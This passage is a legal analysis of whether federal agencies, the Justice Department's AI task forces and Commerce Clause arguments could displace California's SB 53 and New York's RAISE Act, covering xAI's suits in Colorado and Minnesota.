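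The proposal then applies this theory to state law, with Colorado as its main example. Colorado had already replaced the AI Act that Trump criticised in the order. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes the new version as a lighter, disclosure-focused framework. In a footnote, the FTC nonetheless says that the revised law "poses many of the same concerns", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The FTC worries that developers who could be liable for discriminatory results will quietly adjust their models' outputs to avoid such results.

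The proposal makes a very short legal argument for preemption. It concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but asserts that a state law requiring a company to deceive its consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. Three advocacy groups that oppose the proposal, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), objected in joint comments that the FTC had not identified any state law that requires deception.

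They have a point, even about Colorado. If disclosure cures the deception, as the FTC accepts, a developer can obey both governments by adjusting its model to comply with state law and telling users that it has done so. The FTC would do better to argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purpose of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggest the agency could argue that such laws encourage changes to outputs that are hard to disclose fully or consistently. No court has yet ruled on this theory.

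The FTC cannot rely on any other kind of preemption. As Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* points out, Section 5 does not occupy the whole field of consumer protection. Every state has its own consumer-protection laws, and the FTC often works with states to enforce them.

### Why a policy statement binds less than a rule

Unlike a valid agency rule, a policy statement lacks the force of law needed to override state law. It only explains how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it. Even if the FTC adopted its proposal, it would still have to bring a case against a company and prove deception under Section 5 itself. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* calls a policy statement normally "the least binding form of guidance" and describes the FTC's request for comments on this one as curious, but taking comments does not turn the statement into a rule.

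Congress deliberately made it hard for the FTC to write binding rules on deceptive practices. The agency must give advance notice, show that the practice is widespread, and offer a hearing where interested parties can contest the facts. The FTC has taken none of these steps toward a rule on AI accuracy.

In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court held that less formal FTC actions, such as guidance statements and consent orders, did not preempt smokers' claims under Maine's consumer-protection law. The smokers had sued a cigarette maker for marketing "light" cigarettes that it allegedly knew were no safer. A brief from the United States (2008) also addressed the preemption question. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, so the FTC's reading of Section 5 would carry only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

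A valid FTC rule can displace a state law that conflicts with it, so the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was too broad when it wrote in its comments that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law". But in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), an appeals court struck down an FTC rule that treated certain state restrictions on optometrists as unfair practices, holding that the FTC Act gives the agency no jurisdiction over a state acting as a sovereign. The FTC could try to avoid this problem by writing a rule that regulated AI companies and left the states to deal with the resulting conflict with their laws.

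Even some supporters of preemption thought the FTC's proposed statement raised free-speech concerns or might not work in practice, according to *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026). The statement could still influence companies, since a developer may choose to change its product rather than defend itself in an FTC investigation.

### Whether the FTC's theory reaches SB 53 or the RAISE Act

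Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices, almost certainly does not displace either state law. Neither law specifies what a developer's model should say, and a company can publish a safety framework and report an incident without misleading customers. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lied about its safeguards could violate both state law and Section 5. The law firm Arnold & Porter takes a similar view of this type of law, writing that state transparency and risk-management requirements can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users.

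An FTC lawyer trying to find a conflict would have to look at what the frameworks lead developers to do. A company that has published precautions against biological weapons will probably train its model to refuse some questions about pathogens, so some users will not get the answers they asked for. PPC Land notes that the proposal does not precisely define the line between routine safety training and "ideological steering."

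This argument has several weaknesses. The developer chooses the precautions, and neither state requires a model to refuse any particular request. A model that openly declines to answer has not presented a false answer as true. The developer also explains publicly in its framework why the model behaves as it does, though the FTC might want a more prominent disclosure. At most, the argument would support a case against a particular company for hiding what its model does, and that would not give the company a reason to stop publishing its framework.

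### What the state laws do if a federal standard arrives

An FCC standard would threaten the state laws more directly because it would cover the same disclosures and reports. Its effect would depend on whether the FCC had authority to adopt it and whether it was a minimum or an exclusive national standard.

SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law," but this clause adds little because the Constitution already gives federal law priority. A second exception has more effect. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a federal agency's contract for an AI model included secrecy terms, the developer would be exempt from any California disclosure duty it could not meet without breaching those terms. The rest of the law would still apply to that developer.

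Both laws let the state accept an equivalent federal standard even if that standard does not preempt the state's law. In California, the standard must be meant to address catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Once the Office of Emergency Services designates a standard, a developer can notify the office that it will follow that standard instead. Because guidance documents qualify, a federal agency that cannot preempt either law could still write a standard that both states accept.

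Suppose the FCC required developers to report the same critical safety incidents as the state laws do, within ten days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. If the FCC had the necessary authority and made its standard exclusive, its rule would displace the state reporting deadlines. If it set only a minimum, a developer could comply with all three rules by reporting to New York within 72 hours, to the FCC within ten days and to California within 15 days.

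California could also designate the FCC's standard as equivalent, since ten days is stricter than its own 15-day limit. New York would struggle to justify doing so, because ten days is more than three times its limit. If only California designated the standard, a developer would need to make two reports, one federal and one to New York. Neither state has to designate a federal standard, and a weak one would not qualify.

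Designation would also leave most of each law in place, because it covers only incident reporting. Large developers would still have to publish their safety frameworks, and frontier developers would still have to publish transparency reports. California could also still enforce the reporting duty. Once a developer has chosen to comply through the federal standard, failing to meet it violates SB 53, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer even if the FCC does nothing.

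## The Justice Department task force and its court cases

A lawsuit was the only tool in the December 2025 order that could stop a state from enforcing SB 53 or the RAISE Act without a new federal statute or agency rule. The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 and has since taken part in two cases over state AI laws, one in Colorado and one in Minnesota. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, started both cases. Neither concerned frontier safety, and the department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

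### What the task force can do

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January, the day before the order's deadline, in a memorandum to all staff, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Attorney General or a designee chairs it, and the Associate Attorney General, the department's third-ranking official, is vice-chair. Other members come from the offices of the Deputy and Associate Attorneys General, the office of the Solicitor General (who represents the government in the Supreme Court) and the Civil Division. The Attorney General can add others. The task force must consult White House officials about which state laws to challenge.

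Bondi copied the task force's mandate from the order, along with three grounds for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, and that it is "otherwise unlawful".

The preemption ground is of little use against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because no existing federal regulation covers the safety of frontier models. The commerce ground does not depend on a federal statute or rule, so the task force could use it today. The "otherwise unlawful" ground covers any other legal claim, including one that the required disclosures violate the First Amendment.

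The memorandum gave the department no new legal powers. It also named no state law as a target and set no timetable for suing.

### How the United States can sue over a state law

A company that wants to block a state law usually cannot sue the state itself, because states are immune from most private suits in federal court. It instead sues the official who would enforce the law, which is why xAI's suits name the attorneys general of Colorado and Minnesota. The federal government can sue a state directly, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Texas* (1892).

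The department also needs a legal basis for its claim, and no statute lets it sue whenever it thinks a state law is unconstitutional. Courts have allowed it to sue to protect the federal government's own interests. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the department challenged a state immigration law, and the Supreme Court struck down three of the four disputed provisions because federal immigration law preempted them. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Court upheld an order the government had obtained against a rail strike that was obstructing interstate commerce and the mail.

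The department's power to sue to protect a private company's constitutional rights is much less clear. In *United States v. Mattson* (1979), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the government could not sue Montana officials over the rights of disabled people in a state institution, because Congress had not authorised such a suit. If judges treated a developer's free-speech rights the same way, the department could not bring a compelled-speech claim against SB 53 on its own. It would have a stronger basis for a claim about interstate commerce, where *Debs* recognises a federal interest.

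Joining a company's suit avoids much of this difficulty, because the company has its own right to sue. The department can ask to intervene, which would make it a party with its own claims. It can also file a statement of interest, a brief that gives the government's views in a case it is not a party to. Filing a statement is easier, because a federal statute lets the Attorney General send lawyers to attend to federal interests in any pending case. However, the department cannot win a court order for itself that way.

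The department would have a limited choice of court. Federal trial courts can hear any civil suit the United States brings. The Supreme Court can also directly hear a dispute between the United States and a state, though it rarely agrees to. Under the ordinary rules, a suit belongs where the defendant is based or where the main events took place, so the department would struggle to bring a case about SB 53 or the RAISE Act in a state with friendlier judges. It could choose among the four federal districts in California or the four in New York. Appeals would go to the courts that let California enforce its net neutrality law and New York enforce its low-cost broadband law.

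A full case can take years, so the department would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the law while the case proceeds. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it would have to show four things:

- it is likely to win;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- the order would serve the public interest.

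The federal government can usually claim injury when a state obstructs a federal statute. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for California or New York to obstruct, so the Justice Department would have to show some other injury, such as damage to interstate commerce.

Waiting also makes it harder to show irreparable harm. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that an appeals court had refused to suspend a ban on election deepfakes because the state legislator challenging it waited 16 months after the law passed to request a suspension. That court does not cover California or New York, but the appeals courts for those states have also treated long delays as a sign that a request is not urgent. SB 53 was enacted more than 14 months ago and has been in force for 11 months.

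The department does not have to wait for the RAISE Act to take effect on 1 January 2027, because a challenger can sue earlier if enforcement is close enough. But little time remains for a ruling before then. In Minnesota, xAI waited 39 days from filing its complaint for a decision on a preliminary injunction, even though the judge had expedited the case. At that pace, a suit filed on 5 December would produce a decision in mid-January. The department could ask for a temporary restraining order, a faster and shorter emergency measure, but it would have to explain why the matter had become urgent more than eight months after Governor Hochul signed the final text.

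### The Colorado case

Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at school. It required companies that build or use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, twelve weeks before the act was due to take effect. The company made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) groups the claims into four theories: the act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection.

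The department moved to join the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) called this the administration's first litigation move to limit state power over AI. The department's complaint relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and made two main arguments, which the law firm Proskauer quotes. First, the department argued that the act compelled unconstitutional discrimination, because a company could prevent unequal outcomes between groups only by considering race, sex and religion when building and using its models. Second, it objected that the act exempted AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it said authorized intentional discrimination.

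The Justice Department's announcement (2026) mentions only equal protection, and Cooper and colleagues found nothing in the complaint about the Colorado act's effect on other states. The department therefore did not use either of the theories that would matter most for SB 53. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* differs, listing compelled speech and undue burdens on companies among the department's allegations.

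The equal protection claim also made it easy for the department to join the case. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the department can join an equal protection case automatically once the Attorney General certifies that the case matters to the general public. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the department intervene under that law the same day, and Colorado did not oppose the motion.

The task force's role in the intervention is uncertain. The department's complaint cites the order's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, and Colorado's act was the only state law that Trump had criticised by name. But the press release did not mention the task force. It quoted the heads of the Civil Division and the Civil Rights Division, and Bondi's memorandum had not named the Civil Rights Division as a member of the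 task force. The department did not immediately answer a reporter's question about whether the case was part of the work begun under the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then asked the court to put the case on hold. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April. His order, which the Clearinghouse reproduces, stops Weiser from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the act or any replacement. No judge had assessed the constitutional claims. Colorado had simply agreed not to enforce its law for the time being.

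The legislature soon replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, introduced on 1 May and signed by Governor Jared Polis on 14 May. According to McDermott, the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, along with the impact assessments and the disclosures to the attorney general. Companies must instead tell people when AI is used in an important decision about them, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer a way to correct data and get a human review. The attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, a requirement that expires after three years. The start date moved from 30 June 2026 to 1 January 2027.

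The effort to repeal the act began before the lawsuit, which probably hastened it. Polis had wanted changes since signing the original act in 2024, and his working group published the outline of a replacement on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributed the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But nobody introduced a bill until a week after the department intervened.

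The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. Chung's order also covers replacement legislation, so Colorado cannot yet enforce the new law either. If Weiser finishes the rules on the statutory deadline of 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to ask for an injunction. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggested that the rewrite may make some or all of the claims moot, meaning they no longer present a live dispute for a court to settle. The department's claim looks especially vulnerable because the duty it challenged no longer exists.

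California and New York are unlikely to give way so easily. Polis and Weiser had doubts about Colorado's act, and Polis had supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. But Hochul negotiated the final text of the RAISE Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stricter bill.

### The Minnesota case

Minnesota's law, HF 1606, bars anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" people's images with AI. Penalties run up to $500,000. One of the 198 legislators who voted on it opposed it. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July.

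The department filed a statement of interest on 18 August. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* gives the fullest account. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose post makes him vice-chair of the task force, signed the statement. He said the federal government shared Minnesota's aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery but objected to how the state had written its law.

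Most of the brief compared the state law with federal statutes, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025. The act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a complaint. Federal law applies only to people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and covers images of adults only if the person shown did not consent. Minnesota's law has none of these limits. The department gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law could cover because it defines "intimate part" to include the breast.

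The department also used the brief to make the administration's general case against state AI regulation. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), it cited the December 2025 order and warned that states "must be careful not to impose excessive measures" that harm national and economic security. But the department did not ask Frank to grant the injunction. Showing that Minnesota had gone further than Congress was not enough to establish preemption, because a stricter state law does not by itself conflict with a federal one.

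Frank denied the preliminary injunction on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the main passages of his ruling. Frank found that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the law passed "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm". He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured the state "steeply", partly because xAI did not dispute the harm that nudified images cause.

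Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). The case continues, and Minnesota has asked him to dismiss it. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had already changed in Minnesota before the ruling, according to Ticong's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (2026).

### Which arguments could work against SB 53 and the RAISE Act

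The department's equal protection claim would not work against either law. Neither law mentions race, sex or any other protected characteristic, and neither requires developers to adjust a model's results for different groups. Without such a claim, the department would lose its automatic right to join a company's suit. It would need the judge's permission, or have to show that the case could harm a federal interest that the company was not protecting.

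The Justice Department's main argument in the Minnesota case depends on a federal law covering the same subject as the state law. There, the department could compare the state statute with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. No comparable federal law exists for SB 53, though a future federal reporting scheme could change this.

The department could repeat its warnings about a patchwork of state rules and about national security almost word for word. These are policy arguments, though, and would mostly matter when a judge weighed the public interest. They might carry more weight against California than they did against Minnesota, which was dealing with a harm that had already happened to many people and that xAI did not dispute. SB 53 is mainly about disasters that have not happened, so a judge could see less urgency in keeping it in force. But publishing a safety framework is a small burden for a large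 developer, so the department would also have less hardship to point to.

xAI's own claims in Colorado offer more to work with than the department's. A developer could bring the compelled-speech and interstate-commerce claims against either frontier law with fairly modest changes. The federal government would have the stronger footing on commerce, and a developer on speech.

xAI also argued that Colorado's act was unconstitutionally vague, meaning that a company could not tell what it prohibited. A developer could say the same about parts of the frontier laws. For example, it must report certain deceptive behaviour by a model if that behaviour shows "materially" greater catastrophic risk, and two competent engineers could disagree about whether it does. The claim would be much weaker against the duty to follow a safety framework, since the developer writes the framework and can make it as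 precise as it likes. The good-faith exemption in both laws would also weaken a vagueness claim against the ban on misleading statements, but it does not cover a failure to report.

### Whether anyone has threatened to sue

The department is not known to have publicly threatened to sue over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest things to a threat are the draft order's criticism of California's law and the February letter from Evans and Langworthy about the RAISE Act, but neither committed the department to anything. After the Colorado intervention, Cooper and colleagues thought the department might challenge other state AI laws but could not say which would be next. McDermott expected both xAI and the department to challenge Colorado's replacement law.

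Among companies, xAI would be the obvious candidate to challenge the frontier laws. It sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on training data, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a judge refused in March 2026 to block that law. SB 53 was due to take effect on the same day as the training-data law, yet xAI apparently did not challenge it. No other developer or trade group seems to have announced a challenge to either frontier law, though a company could have threatened one privately.

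### The separate Super Intelligence Task Force

In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a second AI task force, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is easy to confuse with the first. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new term for advanced AI. The task force's job is to protect the technology and prosecute those who misuse it, including foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Nothing in the announcement concerned state laws.

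The task force also coordinates the department's criminal and civil AI cases and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported that Trump had announced that body a month earlier.

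| Body | Announced | Leadership | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force (Justice Department) | January 2026 | Attorney General or designee; Associate Attorney General as vice-chair | Challenge state AI laws |
| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | October 2026 | Jay Clayton | Keep the United States ahead in AI |
| Super Intelligence Task Force (Justice Department) | November 2026 | Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss | Prosecute misuse of AI; coordinate the department's AI cases |

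Woodward holds senior positions in both Justice Department task forces. The department has not announced that the new task force replaces the AI Litigation Task Force, and Bondi's memorandum set no end date for the earlier one.

The new group's first major product was guidance to help prosecutors judge whether a company that develops or uses advanced AI has adequate internal controls. In *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), published on 3 December, Weiss urged companies to limit what their AI agents may do, monitor their effects in real time and "welcome independent testing". These recommendations do not displace any state requirement, though a company's response to them could affect how prosecutors treat it.

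### Why the department has not sued

Reluctance to take on California is not the reason. The department has won a permanent injunction against California laws that restricted federal law enforcement. On the day it published the compliance guidance, it also sued Illinois for a second time over tuition for immigrants living in the country illegally.

A better explanation is that no developer has filed a case for the department to join. It entered the Colorado and Minnesota disputes after xAI had sued, and in Minnesota it did not become a party. To challenge SB 53 on its own, the department would have to establish its right to sue and produce its own evidence of harm. A developer could supply both, but most large developers have little to gain from suing. They were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required it, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB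 53 before the legislature passed it. A company that sued would also have to explain publicly why it objected to describing its safety precautions.

A developer may dislike the laws but comply because that is cheaper than a lawsuit, and some may be counting on Congress to override the states. xAI's silence is more informative because the company has sued before, including over a California disclosure law. It may have decided that SB 53 costs it too little to be worth fighting.

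The department also has reason to avoid suing because its legal position is weak and a loss would give other states a precedent to rely on. If the administration has turned to Congress instead, as Jung thought, one attraction is that a single statute could override the state laws, which a series of lawsuits might not achieve.

The administration's priorities have also changed. In Colorado, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon condemned laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", a complaint unrelated to catastrophic risk. By October, the White House was telling AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). When the department launched its new task force in November, Weiss said it had a responsibility to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response". That would make it awkward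 for the department to argue in court that California's incident-reporting requirement unduly burdens companies.

The administration could still argue that companies should report to Washington and not to fifty states. *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) reports that Blanche rejected new AI laws as unnecessary, so officials who want more reporting do not necessarily want it written into statute. The change also came too late to explain most of the year, because the task force had already gone nine months without suing over SB 53 when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. The lack of a willing developer and the weakness of the legal claims explain the absence of a suit throughout the period.

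Enforcement could change the first of these. If California sought a penalty from a developer for departing from its safety framework, or New York fined one for filing a disclosure statement late, the developer would have a concrete injury and a reason to challenge the law. The department could then support the challenge with a brief, as it did in Minnesota, without having to prove its own right to sue.

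## Whether the state laws unduly burden interstate commerce

A challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act under the dormant Commerce Clause would probably fail. This court-made rule bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. Both laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and a developer can satisfy both by following the stricter one. Such a challenge still matters because the Justice Department could bring it without waiting for a new statute or agency rule. To win, the department would need evidence that the laws delay or change AI products across the country, and the leading critics have not produced any.

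### Three limits on state laws

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". It does not say what states may do when Congress has not legislated, so judges have worked out the limits case by case. *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, describes three of these limits.

The strictest rule bars a state from discriminating against competitors from other states to protect its own businesses. Courts look for discrimination in a law's text, purpose and practical effects. They strike down almost every law that discriminates, upholding one only if it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose.

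A state law may also be invalid if it directly controls out-of-state transactions by people who have no connection to the state. The Supreme Court has not settled the exact scope of this limit on state power.

The remaining limit, named after the Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), applies to laws that treat everyone alike but hinder interstate trade. Bruce Church grew high-quality cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and packed them 31 miles away in California. An Arizona official ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that buyers would know where they came from. To comply, the company would have had to spend about $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need.

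The Court held that an even-handed law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce stands unless its burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Judges should also consider whether the state could achieve its aim with less effect on other states. Arizona lost because its interest in promoting its melons was slight, and because courts are especially suspicious of laws that require a business to move work into the state. The Court distinguished safety laws, which it had long allowed states to pass. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are safety laws, and neither requires a developer to move work into the state.

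### What the Supreme Court decided about California's pork law

The leading modern decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to California's Proposition 12. The law bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers outside the state. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them.

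All nine justices rejected the producers' main theory that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the older cases the producers relied on involved states trying to stop out-of-state sellers from competing on price. He pointed out that state income taxes, environmental rules and libel laws also affect what people do elsewhere. But he distinguished *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which Illinois had regulated company takeovers that happened wholly outside the state and involved people with no connection to it.

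The justices disagreed about *Pike* balancing:

| Justices | Could a court weigh Proposition 12's burdens against its benefits? | Had the producers plausibly alleged a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the case continue |

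Six justices kept the balancing test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because only four justices agreed with them on both points.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's reasoning could matter most in an AI case. She thought a court could not weigh a moral objection to cruel farming against financial costs. SB 53 and the RAISE Act aim to prevent deaths and property damage, which are easier to compare with compliance costs. A developer that showed a substantial burden might therefore persuade her to weigh the two, as she declined to do in the pork case. But the state would be relying on public safety, an interest that courts have traditionally respected.

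### How the appeals courts have applied the decision

In *Flynt*, the Ninth Circuit considered a California rule that denies a cardroom licence to anyone who owns more than 1% of a casino-style business, even one operating legally in another state. Cardrooms host card games but may not run casino-style gambling. Cardroom owners argued that California was controlling their investments elsewhere. The judges disagreed because the state was only setting a condition for doing business in California.

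*Pike* claims are hard to win. A challenger must show a "substantial" or "significant" burden on interstate commerce before a court will weigh that burden against the law's benefits. At that stage, judges typically accept the state's account of the benefits unless they are "illusory".

The ruling's approach to out-of-state conduct would fit the RAISE Act well, because New York also places a condition on in-state business. It bars large developers from operating frontier models in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The approach fits SB 53 less well, because California does not make compliance with its duties a condition of operating there.

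New York has a helpful precedent from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *Restaurant Law Center v. City of New York* (2024), the court upheld a city law protecting fast-food workers from arbitrary dismissal. The law covers chains with at least 30 locations, counting those outside New York. The court found that it "plainly does not discriminate" against interstate commerce, because it applies to chains regardless of where they are headquartered. The frontier AI laws' thresholds similarly count a developer's computing power and revenue regardless of location.

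The Second and Ninth Circuits disagree about whether the dormant Commerce Clause applies to cannabis licensing. The Second Circuit (2025) applied it to New York's preference for dispensary applicants with marijuana convictions under New York law. In *Peridot Tree WA, Inc. v. WA State LCB* (2026), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to licensing in Washington and Sacramento. According to Regulatory Oversight's *Circuit Split Emerges on State Marijuana Residency Rules* (2026), the court reasoned that the doctrine need not protect a trade that federal law prohibits. Developing frontier AI is legal, so this disagreement would not affect a case about SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

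### The case against the state laws

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) contains the fullest version of the argument. It was published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote it before Governor Hochul signed or amended the RAISE Act, and their California example was AB 1018, a bill about discriminatory effects of AI systems, not SB 53.

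They start from the choices that pork farmers had. A farmer could convert the whole business to California's standard, separate the pigs bound for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have no such choices:

- **Leaving the state.** A company cannot guarantee that nobody in New York will use its model. If it releases the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot keep them out of any state.
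- **Separating operations.** A developer cannot publish a safety policy for New York alone, because the required disclosures cover the whole model.
- **Passing on the cost.** Many people use free versions of AI models, so there is no price to raise.

They also object that a company in Seattle or Austin would have to publish policies that its staff wrote and carried out there. They cite a 2025 appeals court decision against a Minnesota law as evidence that courts still restrict this kind of reach. That law controlled what manufacturers charged wholesalers for certain drugs, even in sales outside Minnesota, if the drugs later reached a consumer in the state.

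Critics also see little benefit to weigh against the burden on interstate commerce, because they doubt that the procedures the laws require make anyone safer. They argue that a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release something harmful. Honest developers might also neglect everyday safety problems while they write assessments of catastrophic risks.

In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, Frazier (2025), a law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that "a pig is a pig", but a model trained to meet one state's rules will differ from one trained to meet another's. He argued that developers cannot afford 50 training runs, so one state's rules would change or delay the model that everyone gets. This would burden people in other states, who did not vote for the legislators responsible. Frazier argued that this violates the equality of the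 states, since the size of California's economy gives it no authority over other Americans.

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told the same hearing that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the costs of state rules for frontier models would exceed any local benefit, and that state officials lack the classified intelligence that federal officials can use to judge AI risks. He also quoted Hochul, who had said that different rules in different states were not "a model for inspiring innovation".

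### The states' answer

California has a strong defense against any charge of protectionism because SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on some of the state's largest companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves accept that few AI proposals explicitly discriminate against developers from other states.

New York is home to fewer frontier developers, so its RAISE Act falls mainly on companies from elsewhere, but that does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running petrol stations, although Maryland had no oil producers. The ban did not protect local companies, because retail chains from other states could still compete. The RAISE Act likewise gives no New York developer an advantage over a Californian one.

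Frazier's argument about training runs does not apply to either law. Neither state tells a developer how to train its model, so a company can train one model and post one safety framework for both states. The framework may commit the company to precautions that change the model, but the company chooses them. Frazier also accepted that states should be able to "specify disclosure obligations in particular contexts".

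The pork producers had a stronger version of this argument and still lost. They alleged that farmers who did not want to sell in California would still have to change how they housed their pigs, because the national market was too interconnected to separate. Gorsuch also reversed the argument about state equality. He wrote that if a large market made a state's laws more vulnerable, voters in large states would have less power over sales in their own state than voters in small ones.

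Much of a16z's argument concerns start-ups, but the heaviest duties in both laws fall only on large developers. The firm also feared that New York could block the release of an open model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amended RAISE Act contains no such test.

The argument that a developer cannot avoid the law by leaving the state is harder to answer, at least for SB 53. The law's definition of a frontier developer does not mention California. Read literally, the law would require a company to publish a framework even if it blocked every Californian user. An out-of-state developer that did no business in California could compare its position to *Edgar*. It could also cite Chief Justice John Roberts, who gave weight in *Ross* to the claim that Proposition 12 forced compliance on farmers who did not want to sell in California.

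California would reply that its courts presume state statutes do not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so. A judge could therefore read the law as applying only within California, which would avoid the constitutional problem. A suitable plaintiff would also be hard to find, since few companies could have a frontier model, more than $500 million in revenue and no staff or customers in California. New York is less exposed because the bill that Perault and Ramaswamy criticised covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

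Both states can also argue that their residents bear the risk, because a biological attack or a power grid failure could kill people in Los Angeles or New York City wherever the developer trained the model. Thierer may be right that federal officials know more about such threats. That is a reason for Congress to act, but it does not show that states must wait until Congress does. Gorsuch similarly told the pork industry to ask Congress if it needed a single national rule.

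### One incident and two deadlines

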